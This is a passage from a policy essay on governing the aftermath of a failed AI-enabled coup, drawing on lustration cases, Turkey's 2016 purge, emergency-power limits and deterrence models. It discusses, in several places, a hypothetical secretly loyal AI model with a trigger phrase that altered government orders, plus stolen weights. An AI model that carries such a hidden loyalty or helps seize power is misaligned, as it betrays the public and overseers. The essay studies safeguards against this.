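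The danger looks greater when the theory is applied to an AI company. Gonzalez-Ocantos (2024), in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Repression under Authoritarianism*, observes that Nalepa worries less about secret collaborators forming a fifth column than about blackmail preventing them from representing their voters. With engineers, the fifth column is the main worry. A blackmailed politician can give way a little on policy, but an engineer who gives in once and slips a few files into a model's training data may have done everything the blackmailer wanted. Bluffing is also easy, because anyone can fabricate a chat log. Even an innocent engineer may not be certain that no compromising record exists. People in communist countries faced the same uncertainty because secret police agents often invented reports to look productive.

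Known participants pose a different problem because their skills are useful to the state and they may take those skills elsewhere. Ang and Nalepa describe two opposing fears in earlier research, that members of the old elite who stay will use their expertise to capture state resources and that those who are pushed out will go to work for criminals. In *Purging the Police in Nascent Democracies*, Nalepa and Piotrowska argue that a new government will dismiss everyone when the old agents are incompetent or devoted to the former regime, and keep everyone when they are both skilled and loyal. They argue that case-by-case vetting is most likely between these extremes.

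### What separates vetting from a purge

A government frightened by a failed coup may want to remove whole categories of people at once, as Turkey's did after the 2016 attempt. The Council of Europe's guidelines, which accompany the 1996 resolution, limit this by requiring proof of individual guilt. The person must have a lawyer, access to the evidence, a chance to challenge it, an open hearing on request, and an appeal to an independent court. An independent commission should run the process. Disqualification should apply only to posts whose holders could seriously endanger human rights or democracy, and should last no longer than five years, because people can change.

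Ukraine's law on removing officials ignored most of this. President Viktor Yanukovych fled in February 2014 after mass protests, and that autumn a new law removed officials who had held certain posts for at least a year of his presidency, barred them from the civil service for ten years, and put their names in a public online register. Five dismissed officials took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. One had been a deputy regional prosecutor since 2002, long before Yanukovych took office. Another ran a local tax office and lost his job for filing a form four days late because he had been in hospital. An agriculture official lost his because he had held a local Communist Party post in 1990 and 1991.

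The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Ukraine had violated the dismissed civil servants' right to respect for private life. It accepted that the civil service needed reform and that states have wide discretion in dealing with an undemocratic past. A legislature may define categories of people to remove without examining each one if it has strong reasons and draws the categories narrowly, but Ukraine had met neither condition. The judges suggested that it could have assessed people individually and moved some to less sensitive jobs. They also criticised Ukraine for publishing names before anyone could get a review, and for court proceedings that lasted nearly half of the ten-year ban.

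Ukraine had argued that war left no time for individual assessment. The judges replied that the ban was neither temporary nor provisional, and that officials could have acted urgently at first and reviewed each case later. By the same reasoning, a government that has just stopped an AI-enabled coup can suspend people's access immediately, as long as it starts examining individual cases soon afterwards.

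Repairing an unlawful purge is slow. By December 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Polyakh and Others v. Ukraine* (2023), a follow-up to the judgment, most of the five applicants had returned to their jobs and received their lost pay. But parliament still hadn't amended the law, and the Constitutional Court hadn't finished a review that began in 2014. Mits, in *The Polyakh Case*, reads the judgment as allowing lustration that applies to a limited group of people for a limited time.

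The guidelines exempt jobs in private organisations, on the grounds that hardly any such job could threaten democracy. That was reasonable in 1996, but it doesn't hold for an AI company whose models carry orders between twelve government agencies. To vet the company's engineers, a government would need to pass a new law or make vetting a condition of its contracts.

### De-Baathification in Iraq

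Iraq is the best-known warning against removing people by category. In May 2003 the American-led occupation authority dismissed everyone in the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment and banned them from returning. It also dismissed any full party member in the top three layers of management in ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals. Paul Bremer, who headed the authority, expected this to affect about 20,000 people, but most estimates of the actual number range from 30,000 to 50,000.

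In Iraq, a person's rank in the Baath Party was a poor guide to guilt. Dougherty (2014) explains in *De-Ba`thification in Iraq* that many people had joined the party out of fear, or to get a job or better health care. The bans punished some members who had done nothing and missed lower-ranking ones who had committed abuses. The planners also discovered that no official list of members existed, so they had to work from pay records and other people's testimony. The education ministry alone had dismissed 16,149 staff by June 2004, according to *Iraq’s De-Baathification Still Haunts the Country, Holds Lessons for Others* (International Center for Transitional Justice, 2013). Schools suffered so badly that the occupation authority ordered many of the dismissed staff to be reinstated.

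The programme had no end date, and politicians took control of it. Before the 2010 parliamentary election, the commission in charge disqualified more than 500 candidates. Dougherty reports that the main secular list lost more than 70 candidates, while the two leading Shia Islamist lists lost 50 between them. Candidates had three days to appeal instead of the thirty the law allowed. Two of the commission's leaders were running for one of the Islamist lists.

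It is hard to say how much of Iraq's later violence came from these dismissals. The occupation authority disbanded the army in the same month, which left many armed men without work, and looting had already crippled the ministries. The authority's director of operations later testified that he thought critics exaggerated the effects, though he admitted he had no evidence. Iraq was also recovering from the fall of its regime rather than a failed coup. But the administrative lessons don't depend on how much violence the policy caused. ICTJ's *A Bitter Legacy* (2013) advises governments to judge people by their conduct, collect accurate data before vetting begins, keep the vetting body's leaders out of electoral politics, and set a fixed end date.

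### Bars on holding office

Disqualification bars people from holding public office in future, whether or not they hold a post now. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, was aimed at former Confederates. It applies to anyone who swore to support the Constitution as a legislator or official and then engaged in insurrection or rebellion, or helped the country's enemies. The text has no explicit requirement for a criminal conviction. Congress can lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house, and in 1872 it did so for most of the people affected.

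The Fourteenth Amendment's insurrection clause is hard to use today. In 2022 a New Mexico judge relied on it to remove a county commissioner who had joined the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Colorado's highest court then applied it to Donald Trump, but in *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) the US Supreme Court ruled that states can't enforce it against candidates for federal office. Five of the justices added that enforcing it against those candidates requires legislation from Congress.

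A person can be barred from office much sooner than they can be sentenced to prison. Brazil's electoral court barred Bolsonaro from running until 2030 for using his office to spread false claims about the voting system, more than two years before he was convicted of the attempted coup. The objection is that bars take a choice away from voters, and Iraq's 2010 election shows how a governing party can exploit them. A court is therefore better suited to impose them than a commission of politicians.

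Section 3 wouldn't apply to the head of the company in the invented case, who never swore an oath as an official. It could apply to an official in one of the twelve agencies who knowingly helped. Banning the head from directing an AI company would be more useful than keeping them out of parliament, because their power came from running one. British courts can already disqualify people from being company directors for up to fifteen years.

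### Who would face vetting in the invented case

Vetting all of the company's roughly 3,000 employees would repeat Iraq's mistake, so the government should start with what people were able to do. Suppose that 120 engineers could change the models' training data or weights, 30 security staff controlled access and kept the logs, and two officials in each of the twelve agencies approved the purchase. That makes 174 people, including 150 company employees, about 5 per cent of its staff. Some of the forty will be among them. Others of the forty, such as a receptionist who overheard a remark, had no such access and need only give their account.

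The government could suspend the 150 employees' access on full pay and promise each of them a decision within perhaps ninety days. For an engineer, the commission would ask whether they ran or approved the training that created the loyalty, and whether they noticed anything odd. An engineer who knowingly helped should lose the post, as under the Czech law, and may also face trial. An engineer who saw an odd instruction and now reports it fully should keep a job at the same pay, as under the Polish law, though the commission might move them away from training for a while. Before anyone speaks, the commission should make clear that it isn't promising everyone their old access back. Otherwise, those who don't regain it will think the commission has broken its word.

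Security staff are harder to judge because noticing was their job. Someone who left a log unread may have been complicit, but was more often overworked. Carelessness justifies retraining or ordinary dismissal, but not a public finding of disloyalty. The guidelines do allow senior officials of an organisation that committed serious human rights violations to be presumed to have taken part unless they can show otherwise. If the altered orders led to violations of that kind, a similar rule might be fair for the head of security, who had authority over the logs, but not for a night-shift analyst.

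The 24 officials most resemble the politician Ang and Nalepa describe. Most of them probably bought the company's models because they were good, and the purchase proves nothing, since eleven other agencies made it too. But one of them may have accepted a gift or the promise of a job, and anyone who knows about it can use it to threaten that official for years. The commission should ask all 24 to declare their dealings with the company, and treat a false declaration as grounds for removal.

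How widely to disclose a person's answers depends on what that person stands to lose. An engineer mostly fears losing a job, so telling the employer and the commission removes most of a blackmailer's power, and the public doesn't need the name. An elected minister fears the voters, so only publication removes that power. The commission should wait until any appeal is over before it publishes a name.

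The 120 engineers would be difficult to replace. They know how the company trained its models, and investigators need that knowledge to find out what the six did to the models. In Nalepa and Piotrowska's terms, the engineers' competence is high and their loyalty is unknown, so it would be reckless to keep all of them, but the investigation would suffer if all of them were dismissed. The government could borrow engineers from rival companies, but they would need time to learn the systems, and their employers would profit if the company collapsed. It could also use another supplier's AI for some of the inspection, but it would then have to trust that supplier instead.

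An easier answer is to let suspended engineers explain the training process and read the code alongside an outside examiner, without being able to change anything. Those the commission clears can return in pairs, with each approving the other's changes. Quick decisions would also help keep accomplices from recruiting them. An accomplice with a stolen copy of the weights needs people who can run and improve it, and an engineer facing a ten-year ban has more reason to take that job than one who expects to be back at work in three months.

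## Limiting the powers of those who stopped the attempt

Arresting plotters, suspending engineers and searching for stolen weights all require power, and the government that survived the attempt will hold most of it. Some people think this makes the government the greatest danger in the aftermath, because the plotters are in custody while the government has public sympathy, a reason to hurry and a list of enemies it can add to. They want limits on its powers in place before the clean-up starts. Others think a government can't hunt for hidden copies of a hostile AI under such limits, and that people who have just defended the constitution deserve some trust.

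How worried to be depends partly on what governments have done after surviving conventional coups.

### How surviving governments have behaved

Jonathan Powell, who compiled the standard list of coups with Clayton Thyne, once thought that failed coups could help democracy. He and Thyne found that a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that an authoritarian country would become democratic. They suggested that a frightened ruler might open up politics to avoid another attempt.

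Powell later changed his mind. In *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment*, Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) re-examined each of the African cases behind that finding, along with some newer ones. In most of them, the country had started to democratise before the failed coup, or did so because of a different, successful coup. In Mali, soldiers overthrew a dictator in 1991 and promised elections, and the officers who failed to take power that July were trying to stop those elections. Only Zambia gave the older theory some support. Kenneth Kaunda allowed multiparty elections there after a coup attempt in 1990, though mass protests had already forced him to make concessions.

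Powell and his co-authors concluded that a failed coup usually pushes a country further in the direction it was already going. Kenya became a one-party state by law in June 1982. When junior air force men tried to overthrow President Daniel arap Moi that August, loyal troops beat them within a day. Moi then detained opposition leaders, put loyalists in charge of the air force and police, and revoked parliament's right to obtain information from his office. Over the next year he also drove out Charles Njonjo, a powerful former ally, by having other politicians hint that Njonjo was a traitor.

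Burkina Faso was weeks away from an election in September 2015 when part of the presidential guard arrested the transitional leaders. The coup collapsed within a week, parliament quickly dissolved the guard, and the election went ahead in November. Both governments used a failed coup to get rid of people who stood in their way, but only Burkina Faso's was trying to hold a free election. These few cases come from one continent, so they give more reason to doubt the earlier statistic than to draw conclusions about failed coups in general.

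Another team of political scientists measured how far dictators concentrated power in their own hands, using data on 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. They scored this from 0 to 1 based on eight signs, such as whether the ruler personally controls the security services, promotes officers for loyalty, and picks the ruling party's executive. The score rose by 0.009 on average in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when a dictator survived one. Their model predicts a rise from 0.37 to 0.50 over the two years after a failed coup, mostly because rulers took more control of the security forces. The effect over longer periods was weaker and statistically uncertain.

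Dictators who face coups might have been about to grab more power anyway, so the researchers compared 23 rulers who had survived an attempt with a weighted mix of similar rulers who had not faced one. The two groups followed much the same path beforehand, but a year after the attempt the survivors scored 0.06 higher. In placebo tests that repeated the analysis for failed assassinations and for outbreaks of civil war, the researchers found no comparable jump. They think a coup attempt is different because it forces insiders to take sides openly, so the ruler learns much more about whom to remove than from an attack by a lone gunman. The insiders who are left would then no longer be able to credibly threaten a coup of their own.

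Research on individual ministers fits this explanation. A study of more than 23,000 cabinet members in 115 autocracies between 1967 and 2016 found that dictators dismissed more ministers after failed coups. They mostly removed senior ministers and those in strategic posts, and kept the loyal and long-serving ones. In 70 non-democratic regimes between 1976 and 2016, governments were also more likely to tighten restrictions on civil liberties after a failed coup.

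Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, got a more reassuring result. They studied countries worldwide, including democracies, from 1950 to 2019, using the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Successful coups without mass protest lowered a country's score by about one point in the first year. For failed coups without mass protest, the estimated change was about −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a failed coup coincided with a large non-violent campaign against the regime, the predicted gain was around six points over four years. They argue that a ruler who faces opposition both within the regime and from the public has good reason to offer reform.

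Freedom House's *Even When Coups Fail, the Effects Often Linger for Years* (2016) covers 20 countries that had a coup or coup attempt between 2000 and 2013. Three years later, eleven had significantly worse scores for political rights and civil liberties, four had not changed overall, and five had improved. These figures combine successful and failed coups and include no comparison group of countries without coups, so they can't isolate the effect of surviving an attempt.

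These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Polity scale records formal rules, such as those for choosing and constraining a country's leader. A dictator who replaces his generals with his cousins may not change any of those rules, but his score for personal rule will go up. If Powell and his co-authors are right, we should also expect an average effect near zero. When one country gains three points after a failed coup and another loses three, the average change is zero, even though both have changed a lot.

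Most of this evidence comes from autocracies. The studies of personal rule, ministers and civil liberties exclude democracies, and Dahl and Gleditsch include them but don't estimate a separate effect for them. A dictator who purges his generals doesn't have to defend the purge before an independent court or at a fair election, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often an elected government would abuse its victory. They do show why a government might want to, since an elected leader also learns which insiders are disloyal and finds the remaining critics easier to push aside.

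### Turkey after July 2016

Turkey had an elected government and a constitution that limited emergency powers, so its experience is more relevant to democracies than that of Moi's Kenya. On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The conspirators bombed parliament, blocked roads and bridges, and seized a television station, according to *Opinion on Emergency Decree Laws Nos. 667-676* (2016) by the Venice Commission, the constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe. The attempt was over in less than a day, but at least 250 people died. ARY News' *July 15, 2016* (2026) quotes Erdoğan calling it a "great gift from God" the next morning, because it would lead to a purge of the armed forces.

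The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States who had once been Erdoğan's ally. Gülen, who died in 2024, always denied it. The government's case for drastic action resembles the case a government might make about secretly loyal AI. It said Gülen's followers had spent years secretly entering the state, partly by rigging entrance exams. From late 2013 it had tried milder measures, such as disciplinary investigations and transfers, but these had achieved little, allegedly because followers inside the state obstructed them.

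Officials also argued that outsiders underestimated the danger. When the UN human rights office criticised the emergency, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the OHCHR Turkey Report published on 20 March 2018* (2018) dismissed the criticism as meaningless because it ignored severe terrorist threats and an attack on the country's survival. The Venice Commission also condemned the coup attempt. The Council of Europe's *Turkey had good reasons to declare the state of emergency* reports that the commission's lawyers accepted the decision to declare an emergency but objected to how the government used its emergency powers.

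On 20 July, the government declared a three-month emergency, under which it could issue decrees with the force of law without parliament's advance permission. The first decree took effect three days later. By early December, the government had dismissed more than 100,000 civil servants, officers, judges, teachers and academics.

The most detailed figures come from the UN human rights office's *Report on the impact of the state of emergency on human rights* (2018), which says the Turkish government dismissed at least 152,000 civil servants, 107,944 of them named in lists attached to decrees. More than 4,200 judges and prosecutors lost their posts. Turkey's interior ministry put the number of arrests under the emergency at 159,506 by the end of 2017. The government also permanently closed 1,719 organisations and liquidated some 166 media outlets. By the end of 2017 it had issued 22 decrees,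 some of which protected officials from legal liability for what they did under them. UN News' *Turkey’s 18-month state of emergency has led to profound human rights violations* mentions two more soon afterwards.

Ten years after Turkey's coup attempt, the response has reached far more people than were directly linked to the plot. Some 390,000 people have been detained since 2016, according to figures from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group, reported by ARY News. Courts convicted nearly 5,000 people of direct links to the attempt and close to 127,000 of ties to Gülen's movement, a ratio of about 1 to 25. The group's total for dismissals, about 127,000, is lower than the UN's, so these numbers are not exact.

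Turkey's constitution allowed the government to restrict rights only as far as the situation required and only during the emergency, and parliament had to approve each decree promptly. The Venice Commission reasoned that emergency powers must have limits, because otherwise the constitution would contain "a mechanism of self-destruction". It also thought that decrees shouldn't permanently change how the state works. But the Constitutional Court decided in 2016 that it couldn't review the decrees, while the government was dismissing thousands of other judges. Parliament kept renewing the emergency, which lasted two years.

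The largest change made during Turkey's state of emergency outlasted it. Parliament adopted 18 constitutional amendments in January 2017, and voters approved them in a referendum on 16 April, while the emergency was still in force. According to OHCHR, the amendments let the president make laws without parliament and gave him power over judicial appointments. Before the campaign, the state had closed many of the media outlets that might have opposed the change. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* cites official Turkish figures of 190 outlets closed since July 2016. An expiry date on emergency powers is little protection if a government can use them to win permanent ones. To address this, Brazil and Spain forbid constitutional amendments during an emergency.

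Turkey also shows why the public may not restrain a government when restraint matters most. A summer 2016 essay in Jadaliyya called the purge a "countercoup" but noted that most of the public and the main opposition parties supported it. Crowds had faced tanks to defend the government. Dahl and Gleditsch link democratic gains to mass campaigns against rulers, but a crowd that has just rescued a ruler may help strengthen that ruler instead.

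The same essay describes an earlier scare, in which Turkish courts convicted hundreds of officers, journalists and opposition politicians between 2007 and 2013 of belonging to a secret secularist plot. After the government fell out with Gülen, it accepted that much of the evidence was fabricated and blamed his followers for the trials. Turks had therefore heard their government describe two hidden conspiracies in ten years, the first of which it no longer defended.

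The failed coup explains only part of what followed. The political scientist Ahmet Insel told AFP that Erdoğan had already shown authoritarian tendencies, and that the coup sped up the change. This is what Powell and his colleagues would predict, and it suggests that a country with healthier institutions might have come through better. But no government can be sure beforehand that its institutions are healthy enough, and its leaders are the least suitable people to judge.

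### Emergency powers that run out

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, the American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to make emergency powers end. The president could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two, while the legislature met to consider it. A simple majority could then extend it for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent of the votes, the following two 70 per cent, and every extension after that 80 per cent. Opposition members would control the committees that oversee the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of these rising majorities, requiring 60 per cent of the National Assembly for every extension after the first.

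The threshold rises because an ordinary majority is usually too easy to get. The governing party often has one already, and few politicians want to be blamed for ending an emergency too soon. If the legislature in the invented case had 200 members, the government would need 160 votes after about six months, and any 41 members could end the emergency by withholding theirs. This gives the government a reason to use its powers in ways its opponents can accept.

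Turkey shows roughly what Ackerman's scheme would have changed. Erdoğan's party and the nationalists who backed the emergency held about 65 per cent of the seats in parliament. If the other parties had voted against renewal, the emergency would have lapsed around the end of November 2016, and the referendum would have taken place without it. But the government would still have had time to dismiss most of the first 100,000 people. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens took only a month after a failed coup in 1971 to bring in foreign troops and have parliament adopt a constitution that made him executive president. The scheme is too slow to stop a leader like that, so courts would need the power to block individual measures from the first day.

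The more common complaint is that Ackerman's scheme would make the government respond too slowly. Defenders of a strong executive argue that legislators lack the information and speed an emergency demands, and that an attacker won't wait for a vote. The scheme partly answers this objection by letting the executive act alone at first, which would cover all of a four-day attempt and the days after it.

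A harder case would arise if, in the seventh month, investigators found signs of another hidden copy of the weights and 41 members still refused to renew the emergency, perhaps because some of them sympathised with the plotters. The government could still obtain search warrants, prosecute suspects, and ask parliament to pass an ordinary law by a simple majority. It would lose only the power to act without taking those steps. The loss might delay its response by a few days when days matter, but it would also prevent the government from keeping extraordinary powers for years by pointing to a copy that nobody can prove doesn't exist.

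A contained AI-assisted attempt to seize power has no clear end, so a government allowed to keep emergency powers "until the threat is over" may keep them permanently. Fixed expiry dates are a better rule than a test of whether danger remains.

Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind, which he thought could terrify a country without threatening to replace its government. An attempted coup does threaten to replace it, which is a reason to allow broader powers in the first days. It also gives the leaders who survived a personal interest in keeping those powers, so the later limits should be at least as strict as Ackerman's. The percentages should apply to all the seats in the legislature, including those of absent or arrested members, so that a government can't reduce the number of votes it needs by jailing its opponents. The legislature would have to pass these rules before any attempt, since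 afterwards the government would be writing them for itself.

### Who may run the seized models

Turkey's government captured rifles and tanks much like those it already had, but the government in the invented case would capture AI systems that may be better than anything else it owns. Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access to powerful AI as a risk factor for coups, and seizing the systems could simply pass that access from the company to the state. If a secretly loyal model obeys anyone who gives it a certain phrase, an official who learns the phrase could take the place of the original principal.

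No government is known to have taken custody of such a model, so the rules have to come from reasoning and partial comparisons, such as Turkey's treatment of private bodies. The Council of Europe's lawyers criticised Turkey for liquidating associations when it could have put them under temporary state control, and for dismissing civil servants when it could have suspended them. By the same reasoning, the government should put the AI company under a temporary administrator rather than seize it outright or destroy it, because most of its 3,000 staff did nothing wrong and investigators need its records.

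But taking temporary control of an AI company is riskier than taking control of a charity, which would give a minister only a few buildings and a bank account. A minister who controls an AI company might order it to build the next secretly loyal model. A court should therefore choose the administrator, who could pay staff and preserve records but couldn't train new models or give ministers a special version of an existing one.

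The seized weights need a custodian. The security service probably has the best technicians, but it could also do the most with a powerful hacking model. The company's engineers know the model best, but a vetting commission hasn't cleared them yet. A court can keep an encrypted disk in a safe, but has nobody who can examine what is on it. The best arrangement is for the court to keep the disk, a technical team from outside the ministries to examine it, and the court, the team and a parliamentary committee with an opposition majority to hold one key each. If any two of the three keys could unlock the model, a single obstructive body couldn't stop the investigation, and the government couldn't open the model without help from a body it doesn't control. Nobody who knows the trigger phrase should hold a key.

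The law should list what the technicians may run the model for. They need to search for triggers, work out which orders the model withheld or altered during the four days, and compare any newly found copy with the original. They should do all of this on machines with no outside connection. The list should exclude advising ministers, monitoring citizens, breaking into other systems and training new models. Each run should leave a record that the committee can read.

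Ministers would probably object most to the ban on breaking into other systems. An accomplice may be using a stray copy to attack the state, and the government might want an equally capable model to find it. If another company has a similarly capable model, the government can use that. If none does, the government has a stronger case for using the seized model, but it is still a poor choice because it may be loyal to the head of the company and could sabotage the search. If the government insists on using it, a judge should approve each target separately, as with a telephone tap.

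Two-month periods are too long for this power, since a capable model can do a great deal of work in that time. Permission to run the model might last two weeks at a time, under the same rising majorities as the emergency itself, and unless it is renewed, the model should go back in the safe. The court may have to keep a sealed copy for years, until the last appeal is over. A thief could duplicate it in minutes while leaving the original in place, so the court should keep as few copies as possible and log every time anyone opens the safe.

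Some of these limits would slow down investigators who are trying to protect the public, particularly in the first week. Parliament could let the technical team start work on the day of the arrests, with the court and the committee reviewing its records afterwards. The restrictions on what investigators may use their powers for should apply from the start, because investigators lose nothing by them.

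### Safeguards as a way to install allies

Governments that fear an AI-enabled coup may want to put their own people inside AI companies as inspectors or directors. In an online discussion of the work by Davidson and colleagues, one reader raised the cynical possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders would "prevent" such coups by installing allies to supervise or run the laboratories, so that their own side would be in charge if a coup did happen. Another replied that fear of the other side seizing power can make people want more power themselves.

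The record after conventional coups makes the worry plausible. Moi filled the top security posts with loyalists, and the Jadaliyya essay reports that members or supporters of Erdoğan's party replaced most of the people the government purged. Dictators who survive coups pay particular attention to strategic posts, and a post that controls the models carrying orders between twelve government agencies would be among the most strategic. An inspector with access to training could also plant a new loyalty in the models while everyone assumed the inspector was checking for the original one.

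Leaving the company to police itself is hardly an alternative, since that is how six people were able to corrupt its models. Outsiders have to inspect it, and the danger is in letting the head of government choose them. During the emergency, a court or a legislative committee could appoint inspectors from names that both the government and the opposition accept. The inspectors could read code and training records but not change them, and would leave when the emergency ended. They could also agree not to take a job in the company or a ministry for some years afterwards.

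The Council of Europe supported a similar remedy for Turkey's dismissed officials, in which an independent body would examine individual cases and courts could review its decisions. Such a body's independence depends on who appoints its members, and opposition politicians may be as keen as ministers to appoint their own allies. Requiring both sides to agree at least lets each reject the other's loyalists. Ministers have some reason to accept this arrangement, because their opponents may be choosing the inspectors after the next election.

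## Whether punishment prevents a second attempt

Limits on the surviving government are easier to accept if prison sentences will discourage the next group of plotters. Supporters of prosecution usually assume they will, which is plausible, but researchers have tested this surprisingly little.

### A plotter's calculation

*When to Expect a Coup D’État* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) uses an approach from the economics of crime to weigh the gain from a successful coup against the loss from a failed one, each multiplied by its probability. Adding the chance of punishment to this formula gives a rough idea of how much penalties can deter an attempt.

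Suppose a plotter thinks an attempt has a probability *p* of success, which would bring a gain *B*. If it fails, there is a probability *q* of a punishment that would cost the plotter *C*. Doing nothing is worth zero. The attempt pays if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*qC*.

Let *B* be 100 and *q* be 0.5. If *p* is 0.1, the expected gain is 10 and the expected cost is 0.45*C*, so the penalty deters only if *C* is above 22. If *p* is 0.3, the expected gain is 30 and the expected cost is 0.35*C*, so *C* has to be above 86. Tripling the chance of success almost quadruples the penalty needed, because it also makes punishment less likely.

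| Chance of success (*p*) | Penalty needed if *q* = 0.5 | Penalty needed if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 86 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 111 |
| 0.7 | 467 | 259 |

The units are arbitrary, but the lower rows are realistic. Gassebner and his co-authors studied 465 coup attempts, about half of which succeeded. Brookings' *Prospects for Democratic Resilience in Africa During Uncertain Times* (2025) cites a count of 13 attempts in Africa since 2020, of which eight succeeded. Plotters presumably wait until they think their chances are good, so penalties have the least effect on the people who most need to be deterred.

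If AI replaced unreliable accomplices and so raised an attempt's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5, the state would need a penalty nine times as large to deter it equally well. Most democracies have no punishment harsher than life imprisonment, so they couldn't raise the penalty that much. They would do better to lower the chance of success again, for instance with audits and independent suppliers.

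AI could also change *q*. A plot with six members leaves few witnesses, which makes convictions harder, although the company's logs might make up for that. The table shows that a higher chance of punishment can substitute for a harsher punishment. The two count equally in the formula, but *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) cites research on ordinary crime that found people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. That likelihood is only moderate for coups. *How Jair Bolsonaro plotted to steal Brazil’s 2022 election* (De Bruin and Sullivan, 2025) reports an estimate that slightly over 60 per cent of conspirators in failed coups between 1950 and 2010 went to prison or were executed.

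The formula assumes that plotters judge their chances correctly, but people who fail at coups have usually overestimated them. It also assumes that plotters lose nothing by not trying. A president who expects to go to prison for corruption after leaving office has less to lose by attempting a coup. With *p* at 0.1 and *C* at 50, an attempt has an expected value of −12.5, which is worse than not trying for most people but better for someone who expects to lose 20 by stepping down.

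### Why harsh penalties can prolong an attempt

The calculation changes once the attempt has begun. Suppose that on the third day of the invented case, an associate thinks the chance of success has fallen to 0.05. The penalty is 86 whether the associate surrenders or is caught later, and surrendering makes it certain. The associate carries on because the expected loss is then only about 36, given the small chance of winning and the even chance of escaping punishment after a defeat.

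Raising the penalty to 200 makes this worse. Surrender then means a loss of 200, compared with about 90 for carrying on, so the gap grows from 50 to 110. The harsher penalty might have deterred the associate from joining the plot, but it gives someone already in it a stronger reason to stay.

The penalty should stay high for people who persist and be much lower for people who stop. If the full penalty is 200, any penalty below 90 for surrendering makes surrender the better choice. The law would have to offer the reduction before an attempt starts, because plotters can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. The offer might tempt a few people to join, since they could back out with a lighter penalty, but it would also make every plotter trust the others less.

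### The coup trap

Brosio (2025), in *The Coup Trap*, describes a self-reinforcing cycle of coups. There are two broad explanations for it. One is that poverty or weak institutions caused the first coup and are still there, in which case imprisoning the plotters would not remove the causes. The other is that a coup makes the next one easier by showing ambitious people that it is possible to organise one. In that case, a well-publicised failure followed by prison sentences might deter them.

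Gassebner and colleagues tested whether one coup leads to another, using monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. They ran over three million regressions with different combinations of 66 possible causes to see which stayed linked to coups whatever else the model included. When they compared countries within the same region, a previous coup reliably predicted further attempts. When they compared each country only with itself at other times, having had a coup was no longer a reliable predictor. That result favours the explanation from lasting weaknesses, but only slightly, because a country's record can change only once, when it has its first coup. The time since the last coup still seemed to matter a little.

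They also found that governments that repressed their citizens faced more coups. They had expected fewer, because plotters against such governments risk torture or execution. The result doesn't show that repression causes coups, since a ruler who senses a plot may become more repressive. Repressing the public is also different from punishing plotters. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that fear alone keeps a government safe.

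These statistics come mostly from countries that are poorer and less stable than those where the leading AI companies work. Nobody knows whether a single failed attempt would make further attempts more likely in a rich democracy. If coups spread by example, an AI-enabled attempt might be unusually easy to copy, because a successor could reuse the method and perhaps the same model.

### The missing study

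No published study appears to test whether punishing the people behind a failed coup makes another attempt less likely. In Portside's *Bolsonaro Joins a Rogues’ Gallery of Coup Plotters* (2025), the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright say that punishment should deter future plotters and that leaders who escape it are more likely to make a political comeback, but they give no figures for either claim. Researchers could probably test the question using Chin and Wright's dataset of every coup attempt since the Second World War and other researchers' records of what happened to many of the conspirators.

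The closest test concerns a different kind of trial, for human rights abuses under a previous regime. *The Impact of Human Rights Law in Time* (Dancy, 2013) examines whether new democracies that held such trials were more likely to suffer coups or civil wars. The new democracies studied had 35 successful coups and 41 failed ones. Dancy compared the number of trials with what happened the following year, controlling for other factors that make trials more likely, such as earlier repression. More trials were associated with more failed coups, but not with more successful coups or new civil wars.

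Dancy suggests that trials anger some officers enough to attempt a coup, but that by then the public is tired of coups and most of the army won't join in. Alternatively, governments able to hold trials may also be able to defeat coups. Either way, a government that prosecutes should expect trouble in the short term but will probably survive it.

The Philippines shows how hard it is to draw lessons from a single country. Orentlicher cites President Aquino's government as one that spared Marcos's officers and still faced repeated coup attempts. Dancy cites the same government as one that provoked an attempt by prosecuting some abusive soldiers, though the soldiers who rebelled also complained about their pay. In that attempt, in August 1987, Colonel Gregorio Honasan and about 800 soldiers attacked government buildings. Honasan fled by helicopter and was caught that December. The government's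 most obvious mistake in his case was failing to keep him in custody. He escaped from a prison ship in 1988 and took part in a much larger attempt in 1989.

### Trials and amnesties more generally

There is much more research on how trials and amnesties affect human rights and democracy. It mostly concerns torturers and former dictators, so it is only indirect evidence about coup plotters.

The early results conflicted. Sikkink and Walling's comparison of Latin American countries favoured trials, while Snyder and Vinjamuri's study of civil wars did not. Horne (2014), in *Assessing the Impact of Transitional Justice on Democratization in Post-Communist Countries*, describes two other projects. Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter found that truth commissions were associated with less democracy and worse human rights, and that results for trials or amnesties alone were inconclusive.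 They argued that trials and amnesties work best together, because trials establish accountability while amnesties keep dangerous people calm. Oskar Thoms, James Ron and Roland Paris called for "fact-based rather than faith-based claims" after their 2010 review of the field found the evidence thin and contradictory.

Olsen, Payne and Reiter then wrote *Behind Bars and Bargains* with Sikkink, Dancy and Bridget Marchesi, who had been more favourable to trials. It covers 111 transitions to democracy in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Sixty-six of the new regimes held trials and 41 passed amnesties, including 28 that did both. Trials did not lead to more mass killing of civilians in the short term, although sceptics had feared they would. Amnesties may have reduced such killing after civil wars, but the evidence was weak.

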